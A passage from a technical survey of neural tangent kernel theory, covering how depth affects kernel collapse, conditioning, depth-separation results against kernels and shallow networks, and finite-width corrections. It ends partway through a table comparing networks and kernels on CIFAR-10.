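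Two distant pixels have less room to shift together before one leaves the image, so their entry grows more slowly. In a row of four pixels, each layer eventually multiplies the entry for a pixel with itself by 2.62, for neighbours by 2.41, for pixels two apart by 2, and for the two ends by 1. After many layers, the kernel in effect only compares each pixel with itself. At intermediate depths, it compares groups of nearby pixels, and the best depth is where the size of these groups suits the images. When Nichani and colleagues used this kernel to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the test error was lowest at about the depth where Θ best matched the true predictor.

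In this linear model, depth has an effect only because of the image's border. If the image wraps around, so that its left edge adjoins its right, the kernel is the same at every depth. With nonlinear activations, depth matters even when the image wraps around. According to Xiao and colleagues, it eventually does harm because repeated averaging over patches removes the differences between positions. With flattening, a very deep convolutional kernel therefore behaves like a fully connected one and collapses in the same way.

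### Can depth discover locality by itself?

A fully connected network could in principle discover that only a few inputs matter. Mori and Ueda (2020) tested this in *Is deeper better?* with random lists of numbers. Their local labels depend on the sign of the product of two or three particular numbers, and their global labels depend on the sign of a sum of such products over the whole list.

Among trained networks, depth 8 did better than depth 2 on the local labels and worse on the global ones. The kernels of both depths failed almost completely on the local labels. For a kernel that treats all products alike, the difficulty of these tasks depends on the number of possible products. For the local labels, the lists had 500 numbers for products of two and 100 for products of three, which makes 124,750 and 161,700 possible products, while the training sets had on the order of 10,000 examples.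 The global labels used shorter lists, with only 4,950 and 9,880 possible products, so the kernels' better results on them may be due partly to the smaller number of inputs.

Depth did improve the kernel in one case, the global label with products of three, where the kernel worked at depth 8 but failed at depth 2. The shallow kernel probably failed because a shallow ReLU kernel lacks cubic terms when biases are very small, and Mori and Ueda used only very small biases. The gain does come from depth, but larger biases should produce it too.

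On this task, the trained shallow network was more accurate than the trained deep one when each used its best learning rate. The deep network was more accurate only at very small learning rates, where networks stay close to their kernels. So even where depth improves the kernel, it may not improve the network that the kernel is meant to describe.

### Faster training, weaker prediction

Depth can also make training faster by reducing the condition number of H, which limits the speed of gradient descent. Agarwal, Awasthi and Kale (2020) proved in *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* that this number approaches 1, its best possible value, exponentially fast as layers are added. Their theorem requires a nonlinear activation, shifted and rescaled so that its output has mean 0 and variance 1 when its input is a standard Gaussian.

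Ordinary ReLU layers pull inputs together because their outputs are never negative and so have a common part. Shifting the activation removes this part, and each layer then pushes inputs towards right angles. The speed depends on

μ = 1 − (E[z σ(z)])²

which is zero for a linear activation and about 0.27 for a shifted and rescaled ReLU. Suppose that no two training inputs have a cosine above 0.99 or below −0.99. The theorem then guarantees that after 32 hidden layers all the cosines are between −0.5 and 0.5, and every further layer tightens this bound by about 13 per cent. The tangent kernel follows the same pattern at about half the speed.

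Once different inputs have almost no similarity, H is close to a multiple of the identity, and gradient descent fits every example at nearly the same rate. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently deep and wide network with a smooth, bounded activation, the number of steps needed to reach an error ε grows only like log(1/ε), however close together the inputs were.

This is the chaotic phase, in which very deep kernels train easily but can't predict, because the training inputs have no similarity to new inputs or to each other. For the shifted ReLU, Xiao and colleagues' rates imply that each extra layer roughly halves the prediction at a new input. They conclude that good conditioning conflicts with good generalisation in very wide and deep networks.

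Convolutional kernels have a similar trade-off. On the critical line, pooling multiplies the condition number of a very deep kernel by about the number of positions it averages over, so the design that predicts best is also slower to train. Skip connections may help a little. Barzilai and colleagues found that skip connections with α = 1 lower the condition number at finite depths, although it still grows without limit as layers are added. They showed this only for the random-feature kernel.

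Agarwal and colleagues do offer a guarantee for new inputs. If only the output layer is trained and the depth grows like the logarithm of the number of examples N, the excess error is at most of order

(log N / N) × ‖v*‖²

where ‖v*‖ is the norm of the best predictor in the kernel's function space. They warn that the norm depends on the depth and therefore on N. The difficulty is serious. At the depth they use, the kernel is close to zero for almost all pairs of inputs, so the squared norm of any function of ordinary size grows at least in proportion to N. That cancels the 1/N in the bound.

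In experiments on CIFAR-10, fully connected networks with 32 layers trained faster and reached higher accuracy with a normalised ReLU than with batch or layer normalisation. Since all the networks had the same depth, this is evidence that the activation helps, but it doesn't test whether depth does.

### Separating two curves

A narrow kernel can be useful if the data are dense enough. Buchanan, Gilboa and Wright (2020), in *Deep Networks and the Multiple Manifold Problem*, consider two classes of inputs, each lying on its own curve on a sphere. A curve might represent all rotations of one image. With enough hidden layers L, the peak of a fully connected ReLU kernel at zero angle becomes narrower than the gap Δ between the curves. Gradient descent can then correct the output on one curve without changing it much on the other.

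Their main theorem states that gradient descent will very probably classify every point on both curves correctly if the network is deep enough for the shape of the curves and the initial error has a small enough norm under the kernel. They verify the condition on the norm only for two circles with a common axis, where it holds if L is at least a constant times 1/Δ. For circles one degree apart, 1/Δ is about 57.

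The theorem also requires at least L¹⁰ training examples and a width of order L⁹⁹. With 57 layers, that means about 4 × 10¹⁷ examples. Buchanan and colleagues attribute the width requirement to their proof, in which they treat every change in the kernel during training as harmful. They also prove a result for the kernel at the start of training that only requires the width to grow in proportion to the depth.

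Here the gain does come from depth, since nothing in the architecture is specific to curves. But the theorem doesn't show that depth is necessary. Buchanan and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work gives guarantees for a shallow kernel on the same circles. Changing one number can also make a Laplace kernel as narrow as desired.

### Classifiers whose output shrinks to zero

A deep kernel's predictions shrink, but this doesn't matter for classification as long as their signs are right. *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification* (2022) shows that networks of infinite width and depth can be optimal classifiers, meaning that their error rate approaches the lowest any classifier could achieve as the number of examples grows. Whether they are optimal depends on the activation function, which determines which of three types of classifier the network becomes in the limit.

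The collapsed kernel of an ordinary ReLU network predicts the same multiple of the average label at every new input, so the network classifies by majority vote, always assigning the more common class.

The activation h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2 squares the cosine similarity u between two inputs at each layer, so ten layers turn u into u¹⁰²⁴. If one training input has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the new input and another has 0.8, the first ends up about 10⁵² times as similar. The network therefore acts as a nearest-neighbour classifier, copying the label of the closest training example even if that label is wrong.

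With depth, the kernel becomes **singular** if the activation has mean zero but includes a linear part, as the shifted ReLU does. All the small similarities eventually shrink by the same factor per layer, so their ratios converge, and the kernel behaves like a multiple of 1/r^a for inputs a small distance r apart. The prediction is then a weighted vote in which closer examples count for more.

The exponent a follows from two rates. While two inputs are close, each layer multiplies their squared distance by χ, the factor that defines the chaotic phase. Once they are far apart, each layer multiplies their similarity by 1 − μ. Inputs that start closer together spend more layers in the first stage and so lose less similarity in the second, which gives

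a = −2 log(1 − μ) / log χ

For the shifted ReLU, χ is about 1.47 and a is about 1.6.

Whether such a classifier is optimal depends on how a compares with the dimension m of the data. The number of training examples within a distance r grows like r^m, so their combined weight is about r^(m−a). If a is smaller than m, distant examples dominate, and the classifier resembles a majority vote. If a is larger, the nearest few examples dominate. At a = m, every scale contributes equally, so the classifier can average over many examples while still giving more weight to close ones. By this reasoning, the shifted ReLU's exponent of 1.6 is too small for data with two or more dimensions.

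Depth creates the singular kernel, but the activation has to be chosen to match the dimension of the data. A vote with weights 1/r^m achieves the same result without a network. Optimality with unlimited data also does not determine how many examples the classifier needs to become accurate.

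## What can trained deep networks learn that their kernels cannot?

Trained deep networks can learn some functions from far fewer examples than their tangent kernels need. Much of this advantage comes from feature learning, however, and a network with one hidden layer often shares it. To see what depth adds, it helps to separate three claims about a target function:

- a deep network can represent it compactly, with few neurons
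- gradient descent can find that network
- learning it this way takes fewer examples than a kernel or a shallower network would need.

A proof of one claim doesn't establish the others.

### A sawtooth that doubles with every layer

The best-known example of the first claim is a sawtooth that Matus Telgarsky introduced in 2016. It starts from a tent-shaped function on the numbers between 0 and 1, which two ReLU neurons can compute:

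τ(z) = 2 max(0, z) − 4 max(0, z − ½)

This function rises in a straight line from 0 at z = 0 to 1 at z = ½ and falls back to 0 at z = 1. Applying τ L times in a row gives the sawtooth. Each application adds a hidden layer, so L here is the number of hidden layers, one less than the depth.

- **L = 1:** there is one peak, at ½.
- **L = 2:** τ(τ(z)) peaks wherever τ(z) = ½, which happens at ¼ and ¾.
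- **L = 3:** there are four peaks, at ⅛, ⅜, ⅝ and ⅞.

For instance, z = 0.3 becomes 0.6 after one layer, 0.8 after two and 0.4 after three. As z runs from 0 to 1, the tent rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so whatever the later layers compute appears twice. With L hidden layers, 2L neurons produce 2^(L−1) peaks. A network with one hidden layer needs a separate neuron for every bend in the curve, so it needs at least 2^L − 1 neurons. For L = 10, the deep network uses 20 neurons and the network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,023.

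Telgarsky's result involves neither a kernel nor training. Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, added the comparison with the kernel by placing the sawtooth on a circle, where the NTK's eigenvalues fall with frequency k like 1/k² at every depth. About 99 per cent of the sawtooth's variance lies in a single wave, whose frequency doubles with each layer. Each doubling quadruples the sawtooth's squared norm under the kernel, so the squared norm grows like 4^L with the number of layers L.

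From this they derive that regression with the NTK, at any fixed kernel depth, needs at least on the order of 4^L examples. The best possible method needs at most about L⁴, ignoring logarithms. That method can be designed for targets that are narrow networks with L hidden layers and limited weights, and it can search through all such networks. At L = 12 the two figures are about 17 million and 21,000, ignoring constant factors.

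The figure of 4^L is probably too high. It comes from a bound for the hardest function of a given norm, applied to the sawtooth. But the sawtooth has 2^L straight pieces, and a kernel that interpolates well should need only a few examples on each, which suggests that it needs closer to 2^L examples in total. That is still exponential in depth, but it exceeds L⁴ only above L = 16, whereas 4^L exceeds it above L = 4.

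The sawtooth doesn't support the second claim either, because gradient descent doesn't find it. Ganguli and Constantinescu trained networks with up to 2L layers and 256 neurons per layer, and tried residual connections, normalisation and several optimisers. From L = 5 upwards, every network ended with an error of about 1/12, the same as always predicting the average. Trained networks therefore don't learn the sawtooth from fewer examples. An ideal method would, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently.

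Smooth targets show no exponential gap. When the target was a cosine wave of frequency 1 to 5, both the kernel and a trained network with one hidden layer learned it well. With 5,000 examples the kernel was more accurate, with errors of around 10⁻¹¹ against the network's 10⁻⁷. The kernel does badly only on functions that oscillate quickly but that a small network can represent.

### Gaps that one hidden layer is enough to produce

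A kernel can fail on a target that involves no depth at all. Yehudai and Shamir, in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, considered predictors of the form

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ fᵢ(x)

where the r features fᵢ are fixed before training. They proved that such a predictor can't efficiently approximate even a single ReLU neuron. If the d inputs are independent Gaussian numbers and the mean squared error is to be 1/50 or less, then either the number of features or the largest coefficient must be exponential in d. Gradient descent learns a single neuron without difficulty.

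A simpler case shows where the problem comes from. Let the target be w·x for some unit vector w, and let the features be wᵢ·x for r random directions wᵢ. If r is at most d/2, the squared error is very likely to be at least ¼, because the random directions span a space that misses much of w. A trained neuron avoids this by turning its weights towards w. If the directions are fixed, this linear target needs about d features, while a target with a ReLU needs exponentially many.

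The theorem also covers tangent features, but there it guarantees only that some hard neuron exists. The hard neurons are also unusually steep. With d inputs, their weight vectors have norm d², which is 10,000 for 100 inputs. Yehudai and Shamir prove in the same paper that networks close to their random features can learn low-degree polynomials.

The highest degree of polynomial that the NTK can learn depends on the number of examples. Wang, Nichani and Lee report in *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that Ghorbani and colleagues proved the NTK needs on the order of d^k examples to learn any polynomial of degree k on a sphere in d dimensions. This holds even for (w·x)⁵, which depends on only one direction, because the kernel treats all directions alike. A trained network with one hidden layer can turn its neurons towards w and then fit a function of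 the single number w·x. Ghorbani and colleagues' 2020 paper *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* attributes the advantage of networks to this kind of low-dimensional structure in the target.

Parities are another example. The inputs are d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the target is the product of k of them. Ganguli and Constantinescu compared the NTK of a depth-4 network with a trained network that had one hidden layer of 512 neurons. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

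| Inputs | Numbers multiplied | Examples | Kernel error | Network error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 5,000 | 0.76 | 0.00005 |
| 30 | 4 | 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.0000003 |
| 50 | 4 | 5,000 | 1.09 | 0.07 |

As in Mori and Ueda's tests, the task gets harder for the kernel as the number of possible products grows. With 30 inputs there are 27,405 products of four but only 4,060 products of three, and the kernel had begun to learn products of three at 5,000 examples.

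Ganguli and Constantinescu offer the parity in place of the sawtooth, as a function that gradient descent can learn. Their reason is that a deep network can build the parity's product by multiplying pairs. But the network that learned it had a single hidden layer, so the experiment doesn't test depth, though it is good evidence for feature learning.

### How three layers divide the work

A third layer helps when the target depends on a feature that is itself a complicated function of the input. Wang and colleagues study targets of the form g(p(x)), where p is a polynomial of degree k in d Gaussian inputs and g is a polynomial of degree q in one variable. If k and q are both 3, the target has degree 9. With d = 40, a kernel needs on the order of 40⁹ examples, or about 260 trillion, while a trained network of depth 3 needs on the order of 40³, or 64,000.

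The network has a bottleneck. Its first part combines many random neurons into a single number,

b(x) = Σⱼ uⱼ σ(vⱼ·x + sⱼ)

and its second part adds a flexible function of that number. Training has two stages:

1. The second part starts at zero, so the output is b(x). Gradient descent trains only the coefficients uⱼ, which makes b(x) the best approximation to the target by a polynomial of degree k. This takes about d^k examples, and the result is close to a multiple of p(x).
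2. Gradient descent then holds b fixed and trains the second part to turn b(x) into g(p(x)). Since this is a function of one number, the examples it requires hardly depend on d.

It may seem odd that the first stage finds p, when the labels only reveal g(p(x)). The reason is that p is a sum of many independent terms, so its values are nearly Gaussian. Take g(z) = z³ and write it as

z³ = 3z + (z³ − 3z)

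For a Gaussian z, the part in brackets is uncorrelated with z. When p(x) replaces z, the first part becomes 3p(x), which has degree k, and the second consists almost entirely of higher-degree polynomials. The best degree-k approximation is therefore about 3p(x), with an error that shrinks like 1/√d.

The method fails if g has no linear part. For g(z) = z² − 1, the best approximation of degree k is close to zero, so the first stage has nothing to learn. The theorem therefore requires the average slope of g to be nonzero.

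Each stage on its own is kernel regression with fixed random features, but the whole procedure isn't, because the second stage compares inputs by the number b(x), which the first stage learned from the labels. Upper layers here use what lower layers have learned, which they can't do in the kernel regime.

Training in stages makes the proof manageable but doesn't seem to be essential. Wang and colleagues also trained all the weights together with a common optimiser, for 16 to 40 inputs and a cubic p. The network learned the target from roughly d³ examples, and the correlation between b and p approached 1 as the number of examples passed that level.

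The proof compares the network only with kernels, so it leaves open whether a trained network with one hidden layer could learn these targets. Existing guarantees for such networks don't cover them. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) compares deep networks with both kernels and shallower networks. In its main example, the target projects the d inputs onto √d fixed directions, applies a cubic polynomial to each projection, adds up the results and passes the sum through tanh.

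- **A kernel** needs about d² examples to learn the quadratic part of the target and d³ to learn the cubic part.
- **A network of depth 2** needs about d^1.5 examples to find the directions, since there are √d of them with d weights each. It then works in √d dimensions, where a cubic polynomial also costs d^1.5. The next terms that tanh produces have degree 6 and cost d³.
- **A network of depth 3** finds the directions from about d^1.5 examples as well. Its second hidden layer can then learn the sum, which leaves the output layer with a function of one number, so the network learns the whole target from d^1.5 examples.

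With 10,000 inputs, d^1.5 is a million, d² is a hundred million and d³ is a trillion.

Dandi and colleagues prove that a depth-3 network can learn a simplified version of such targets under an artificial training schedule. The schedule trains one layer at a time, keeps each first-layer neuron's weight vector at a fixed length, and gives the second layer a single large step. The limits for depth 2 come from a heuristic argument, which simulations with more ordinary training supported. In these simulations, the kernel needed about d²/2 examples to beat guessing, while both networks started to learn at about d^1.5. The deeper network reached a lower error than the theoretical limit for depth 2.

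### Layers that correct each other

In practice all the layers usually train at once, and a lower layer may then learn a feature that is only roughly right. Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, study this for targets of the form

F(x) + αG(F(x))

where F is a simple function and the second term is a smaller, more complicated correction built from it. They prove that stochastic gradient descent can learn such targets with a residual network of depth 3, whatever the distribution of the inputs. If F is linear and G is a polynomial of degree k, the network needs on the order of d/α⁸ examples. For some simple input distributions, any kernel method needs on the order of d^k.

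With α = 0.1, the network's squared error falls to about 0.0001, while the kernel's stays above 0.01 unless it has that many examples. But 1/α⁸ is then 100 million, so for 100 inputs, ignoring constants, the network needs fewer examples than the kernel only if k is above 5.

The network's error doesn't fall to zero, because the first hidden layer can't represent the correction αG(F). In trying to fit the whole target, it learns F with an error of about α, and the second hidden layer inherits that error. In a follow-up, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, show how upper layers can repair the lower ones. Their example is

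x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1 (x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

The lower layers can build polynomials of degree 4, and the feature they ought to learn is x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, since the rest of the target is a simple function of it and x₃². But the squared term contains 0.1x₃⁴, which also has degree 4. When the lower layers train alone, the closest fit may be

(x₁² + √0.1 x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴

and x₃ has contaminated the feature. If training stopped there for the lower layers, the upper ones would have to build on a faulty input. When all the layers train together, the upper layers begin to fit the squared term, which removes it from the remaining error. Gradient descent then has no reason to keep x₃ in the lower layers, and the feature moves back towards x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴. The improved feature makes it easier for the upper layers to fit the squared term, and so on.

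Allen-Zhu and Li prove that this process works for L-layer networks whose activation squares its input. A variant of stochastic gradient descent learns target polynomials of degree 2^L, with the running time and number of examples both polynomial in d. Any kernel method needs at least d^(c2^L) examples or computing steps, where c is a constant, and so does any network with one hidden layer whose activation is a polynomial of degree up to 2^L.

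The theorem applies only to targets in which each layer is much narrower than the one below and contributes much less to the output. The number of layers must also grow more slowly than log log d, where d is the number of inputs. For a million inputs, log log d is about 2.6, so the theorem gives no practical guarantee for a network with dozens of layers.

### Hierarchies of any depth

Cagnetta and colleagues (2024) proposed the random hierarchy model, a target that can have any number of levels. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*. The label is a symbol, and a rule replaces it with a string of s new symbols. Further rules replace each of those with s more, and so on for L levels. Each symbol has m possible replacements, chosen at random, and no string can come from two different symbols. The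 network receives only the s^L symbols at the bottom and has to recover the label.

Cagnetta and colleagues conjectured from experiments and heuristic arguments that a deep network needs about m^L examples and a shallow one about m^(s^L). For s = 2, m = 4 and L = 3 levels, the inputs are 8 symbols long, and the deep network would need about 64 examples and the shallow one about 65,536. With a fourth level, these numbers rise to 256 and 4.3 billion.

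A deep network can learn the hierarchy by finding synonyms, which are strings that come from the same symbol. Replacing a string with a synonym never changes the label, so synonyms have the same label probabilities, while strings that aren't synonyms usually have slightly different ones. At the bottom level the difference is about m^(−L/2). A probability estimated from N examples is off by about 1/√N, so detecting the difference takes around m^L examples. Once the first layer gives all synonyms the same representation, the remaining problem is the same but with one level fewer and an input s times shorter.

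Ren and colleagues proved in 2026 that gradient descent can do this. Their convolutional network has L layers, each of which applies fixed random features to a group of s symbols and then a trainable matrix. Starting from the bottom, each layer learns to predict the label from the first group at its level. The procedure repeats the two-stage method of Wang and colleagues L times. It needs about m^L examples, and its width and number of steps are polynomial in m^L. It needs no information about the intermediate symbols. No one has yet proved the other half of the conjecture, that shallow networks need m^(s^L) examples.

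Training from the bottom up works here because the labels correlate with the lower-level parts and each layer learns nothing that belongs to higher levels. In the example with x₃, the second condition fails, so the lower layers need correction later. Dandi and colleagues also have a result for any number of levels, but it assumes that the lower layers have already recovered their features perfectly. A single training step then recovers the next feature.

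Another approach supplies the intermediate steps as labels. In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026), each training example carries many labels. A photograph might have labels for dark regions, curved lines, wheels and cars. The simplest labels are simple functions of the input, and every other label is a simple function of simpler labels. Daniely proves that residual networks trained layer by layer learn all the labels from a polynomial number of examples, however many levels the hierarchy has. The training procedure doesn't require any information about which labels are simpler.

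These hierarchies can be very deep. Any circuit of polynomial size can appear in one, including a circuit for a cryptographic function that would probably be impossible to learn from its final output alone. Earlier results covered only targets that circuits of logarithmic depth can compute. The deeper targets become learnable because the training data include intermediate labels, which the random hierarchy model does not provide.

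### Where depth itself is necessary

The results support the three claims to different degrees. The table gives orders of magnitude and leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Target | Network that gradient descent trains | Examples for the network | Examples for a kernel | Evidence that a shallower network does worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sawtooth with L hidden layers | none found | L⁴, for an ideal method only | exponential in L | proof that it needs exponentially many neurons |
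| Product of k inputs | depth 2 | 10,000 in a test with d = 30, k = 4 | d^k | none |
| g(p(x)) | depth 3 | d^k | d^(kq) | none |
| Sum of √d cubic terms, then tanh | depth 3 | d^1.5 | d² for the quadratic part | heuristic argument and simulations |
| F + αG(F), with G of degree k | depth 3, residual | d/α⁸ | d^k | none |
| Polynomials of degree 2^L | L layers | polynomial in d | d^(c2^L) | proof for polynomial activations and one hidden layer |
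| Random hierarchy model | L layers, convolutional | m^L | no proof | conjecture and experiments |
| Hierarchy of labels | residual, any depth | polynomial, with intermediate labels | no proof | some labels need great depth to compute |

Most of the gaps between networks and kernels have been proved, but most of those between deep and shallow trained networks rest on conjectures or heuristics. When a shallow network can represent the target, it is hard to prove that no training method would learn it.

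Wang and colleagues describe one result of that kind, by Safran and Lee (2022), for the function that is 1 outside a ball and 0 inside it. Gradient descent learns this function efficiently with a network of depth 3, but no network of depth 2 and polynomial size can even approximate it. Ren and colleagues note that existing depth separations that include training do not go beyond comparing two and three layers.

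### Do natural data look like these targets?

A common objection is that theorists build these targets to suit the network. Ren and colleagues' network groups its inputs into the same strings of length s as the hierarchy and has one layer per level. Wang and colleagues use a bottleneck that passes on one number to learn targets that contain one hidden feature. Allen-Zhu and Li train deep networks on targets that are networks of the same type.

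A hierarchical structure isn't enough by itself, either. Suppose a target computes three hidden features and outputs only the sign of their product. Dandi and colleagues' theorem excludes this case because the labels don't correlate with any single feature, so the lower layers get no useful signal at first. The same kind of obstacle stops the first stage for g(z) = z² − 1. Each level of the hierarchy has to affect the label in a way that a layer can detect before the layers above it have learned anything.

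The objection doesn't affect the narrower conclusion that a fixed kernel can't account for everything deep networks learn, because one counterexample is enough to establish it. The objection does matter if the counterexample is meant to explain what happens in practice, because real images and text would then need to have a similar structure.

Daniely argues that real data have a hierarchy of labels that a network can learn, because people supply the labels. Someone who recognises a car can also point out its wheels and windows, and each of these labels reveals part of how the brain reached its answer. Daniely formalises this by modelling the brain as a circuit and each label as a majority vote among randomly chosen parts of it. With enough such labels, a learnable hierarchy almost certainly exists. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't test it on real data. Daniely also acknowledges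 that real training examples usually come with only one of their correct labels.

Favero reports more direct evidence from diffusion models, which generate images or text by gradually removing noise. A theory based on hierarchical grammars, of the same kind as the random hierarchy model, predicts an abrupt transition during generation, and experiments with images and language confirmed this. The result supports the idea that natural data are compositional, but it doesn't measure how much of a deep classifier's advantage comes from this structure.

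Allen-Zhu and Li checked two of their assumptions on photographs. Their theory requires each extra layer of the target to contribute less than the one before. On CIFAR-10, a network with two hidden layers classified more than 75 per cent of the images correctly, and going from depth 7 to 8 added less than one percentage point. They also trained only the first layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, for 80 passes through the data, until its features stopped improving. When they trained all the layers together afterwards, the first layer's features improved again. This fits backward feature correction, although the evidence is mainly visual.

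Kernels are less accurate than trained networks on natural images. Allen-Zhu and Li (2019) quote accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 96 per cent for a residual network, 77 per cent for a tangent kernel and 85 per cent for a random-feature kernel. But the models in that comparison differ in several ways. Arora and colleagues compared convolutional networks with their kernels more evenly and found a gap of only about six points. That gap could come from a hierarchy in the images, from features that a single hidden layer could also have learned, or from both.

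## How do deep networks behave once their features move?

A plain network leaves the kernel regime as it gets deeper, unless it also gets wider. At finite width, a deep network's empirical kernel varies with the random initial weights and changes from the first training step. On photographs, trained convolutional networks usually outperform their kernels, and in at least one careful test their advantage grew with the amount of data. Newer theories describe networks of infinite width and depth whose features do move. They explain how to choose settings that work at any depth, but not whether deeper networks generalise better.

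### Depth divided by width

A single wide layer adds very little randomness to the kernel, but many layers multiply it. A ReLU layer with n neurons and the usual initialisation multiplies the squared length of its input by the average of 2 max(0, z)² over n independent Gaussian numbers z. Each term has mean 1 and variance 5, so the average has mean 1 and variance 5/n. Its mean square is 1 + 5/n, and over L layers the mean squares multiply to

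(1 + 5/n)^L ≈ e^(5L/n)

Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the empirical tangent kernel of a ReLU network behaves in the same way. For a single input x at the start of training,

E[K(x, x)²] / E[K(x, x)]² ≃ e^(5L/n)

where E is the average over random draws of the weights, and ≃ means equal up to constant factors that don't depend on L or n. If every draw gave the same kernel, the ratio would be 1.

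They also calculated how far the kernel moves when gradient descent takes one step on x alone, using the squared loss. Relative to the kernel's average, and per unit of learning rate, the average change is

E[ΔK(x, x)] / E[K(x, x)] ≃ (L² / (n n₀)) e^(5L/n)

where n₀ is the number of inputs. At a fixed depth this shrinks like 1/n, in line with the theorem of Jacot and colleagues. If the depth grows in proportion to the width, however, the kernel remains random no matter how wide the network becomes.

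Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, replaced the unknown constants in the first result with an exact limit. Write r for L/n. For a network without biases, their formulas imply that the ratio tends to

(e^(5r) / 2r) × [1 − (1 − e^(−4r)) / 4r]

This is smaller than e^(5r) because the kernel sums contributions from all layers, and their random errors partly cancel. The table applies the formulas to three network shapes. The last column assumes 784 inputs, as for a small image of a digit, and omits the unknown constant.

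| Shape | L/n | e^(5L/n) | Exact ratio | Standard deviation of the kernel, relative to its mean | First-step change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 10, width 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.19 | 0.00013 |
| Depth 100, width 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.65 | 1.45 | 0.67 | 0.021 |
| Depth 100, width 200 | 0.5 | 12.2 | 6.9 | 2.4 | 0.78 |

The kernel can't be negative, so a standard deviation of 2.4 times the mean implies that a few draws give very large values and most give values below the mean. The infinite-width kernel is then a poor guide to any particular network.

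As noted earlier, the kernel of depth 300 failed on handwritten digits, while the trained network of the same depth reached 98 per cent accuracy. These formulas show how large the randomness could have been. A network of depth 300 would need a width of about 110,000 to keep the standard deviation below 10 per cent of the mean.

Hanin and Nica's results suggest that deep networks can adapt their kernels to the data, but the formulas measure only how much the kernel changes, not whether the change is useful. The formulas also cover only one input and one training step, and Hanin and Nica say it is unclear what happens with larger batches or pairs of different inputs. They add that training becomes numerically unstable unless L/n is fairly small. They therefore conjecture a regime of weak feature learning, in which L/n is small enough for stable training but large enough for the kernel to respond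 to the data.

### What the initial weights change

The results above use the usual initialisation, which lies on the boundary between the ordered and chaotic phases. Seleznova and Kutyniok extended them to both phases, for networks that also train their biases, by letting depth and width grow together in a fixed ratio.

- **In the chaotic phase**, the spread of the kernel also grows exponentially with L/n, and the relative change in the first step tends to infinity.
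- **In the ordered phase**, the spread tends to zero and so does the change in the first step.

Seleznova and Kutyniok conclude that deep plain networks can follow the kernel theory only in the ordered phase. A network in this phase is effectively shallow, because the weights' contribution to the kernel shrinks exponentially with depth, leaving the biases. A bias k layers below the output contributes in proportion to χ^k, where χ is the factor that defines the phases. At χ = 0.9, the top 20 layers contribute nearly 90% of the total, no matter how many layers are below them.

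The protection depends on the biases. In a ReLU network without biases, rescaling the initial weights multiplies the whole kernel by a constant, so its relative spread is the same in all three phases.

Even with biases, the kernel of a very deep plain network is most reliable in the phase where training is least practical.

Seleznova and Kutyniok also trained networks of depth 20 and width 300 on handwritten digits, using Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. At the start, the kernel did not depend on the labels. During training, it came to assign higher similarity to pairs of digits from the same class than to pairs from different classes. This happened fastest early on, and the kernel changed appreciably even in the network that started in the ordered phase. The first-step theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a constant kernel over a whole training run.

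### Why residual networks start closer to their kernels

Skip connections can remove the exponential dependence on depth. Littwin, Galanti and Wolf (2020), in *On Random Kernels of Residual Architectures*, proved that for a residual network with m layers in each block, the ratio E[K²]/E[K]² is at most about

exp[ 5m/n + (C/n) Σ_ℓ α_ℓ² / (1 + α_ℓ²) ]

where α_ℓ is the branch scale of block ℓ and C is a constant. (They write α for the square of the branch scale.) With α = 1/√L the sum stays below 1 at any depth, so the ratio tends to 1 as the width grows, even if the depth grows at the same time. With α = 1 the sum is L/2, and the exponential growth in L/n returns. The condition that keeps the spread small is the same one that stops the residual kernel from collapsing, a bounded total correction Lα².

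They proved a stronger result for DenseNets, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers. The bound for these networks depends only on the width, not on the depth or the scale of the weights.

These bounds imply that a plain network must widen in proportion to its depth L to keep the kernel's relative spread fixed, so its number of weights grows like L³. A DenseNet needs only about L² weights, and a suitably scaled residual network about L.

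Littwin and colleagues measured the spread in networks of width 500, using 5,000 random draws at each depth. The spread grew exponentially with depth in plain networks and stayed nearly constant in residual networks and DenseNets. When they used the empirical kernels for regression on 2,000 handwritten digits, with the width fixed, extra layers made the plain kernels less accurate, but not the residual or DenseNet kernels. On 43 small datasets, some of the narrower networks with skip connections gave kernels that improved by 4 to 5 per cent with depth.

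That improvement probably comes from the random features that each block adds, which bring the empirical kernel closer to its infinite-width limit. It is a gain from depth at finite width, but adding width would also bring the kernel closer to that limit.

All of this concerns random networks before training. Practitioners build very deep networks with skip connections, so the randomness that comes with a large L/n probably isn't what makes depth useful. But a residual network that starts close to its kernel can move away from it during training.

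### Networks and kernels on the same photographs

In 2020, several groups measured how much accuracy the kernel approximation loses. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) is the most systematic comparison. Using 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images, it compares three architectures with their exact infinite-width kernels. The architectures are a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 2,048 neurons and two eight-layer convolutional networks with 512 channels, one with flattening and one with pooling.

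Their basic networks used a small constant learning rate, where the kernel theory should work best. They then added ordinary training practices that break the correspondence, namely a large learning rate, early stopping and weight decay (a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero). The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Architecture | Tangent kernel | Basic network | With the three practices | Average of 64 basic networks |
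|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 58.3 | 46.2 | 55.4 | 58 |
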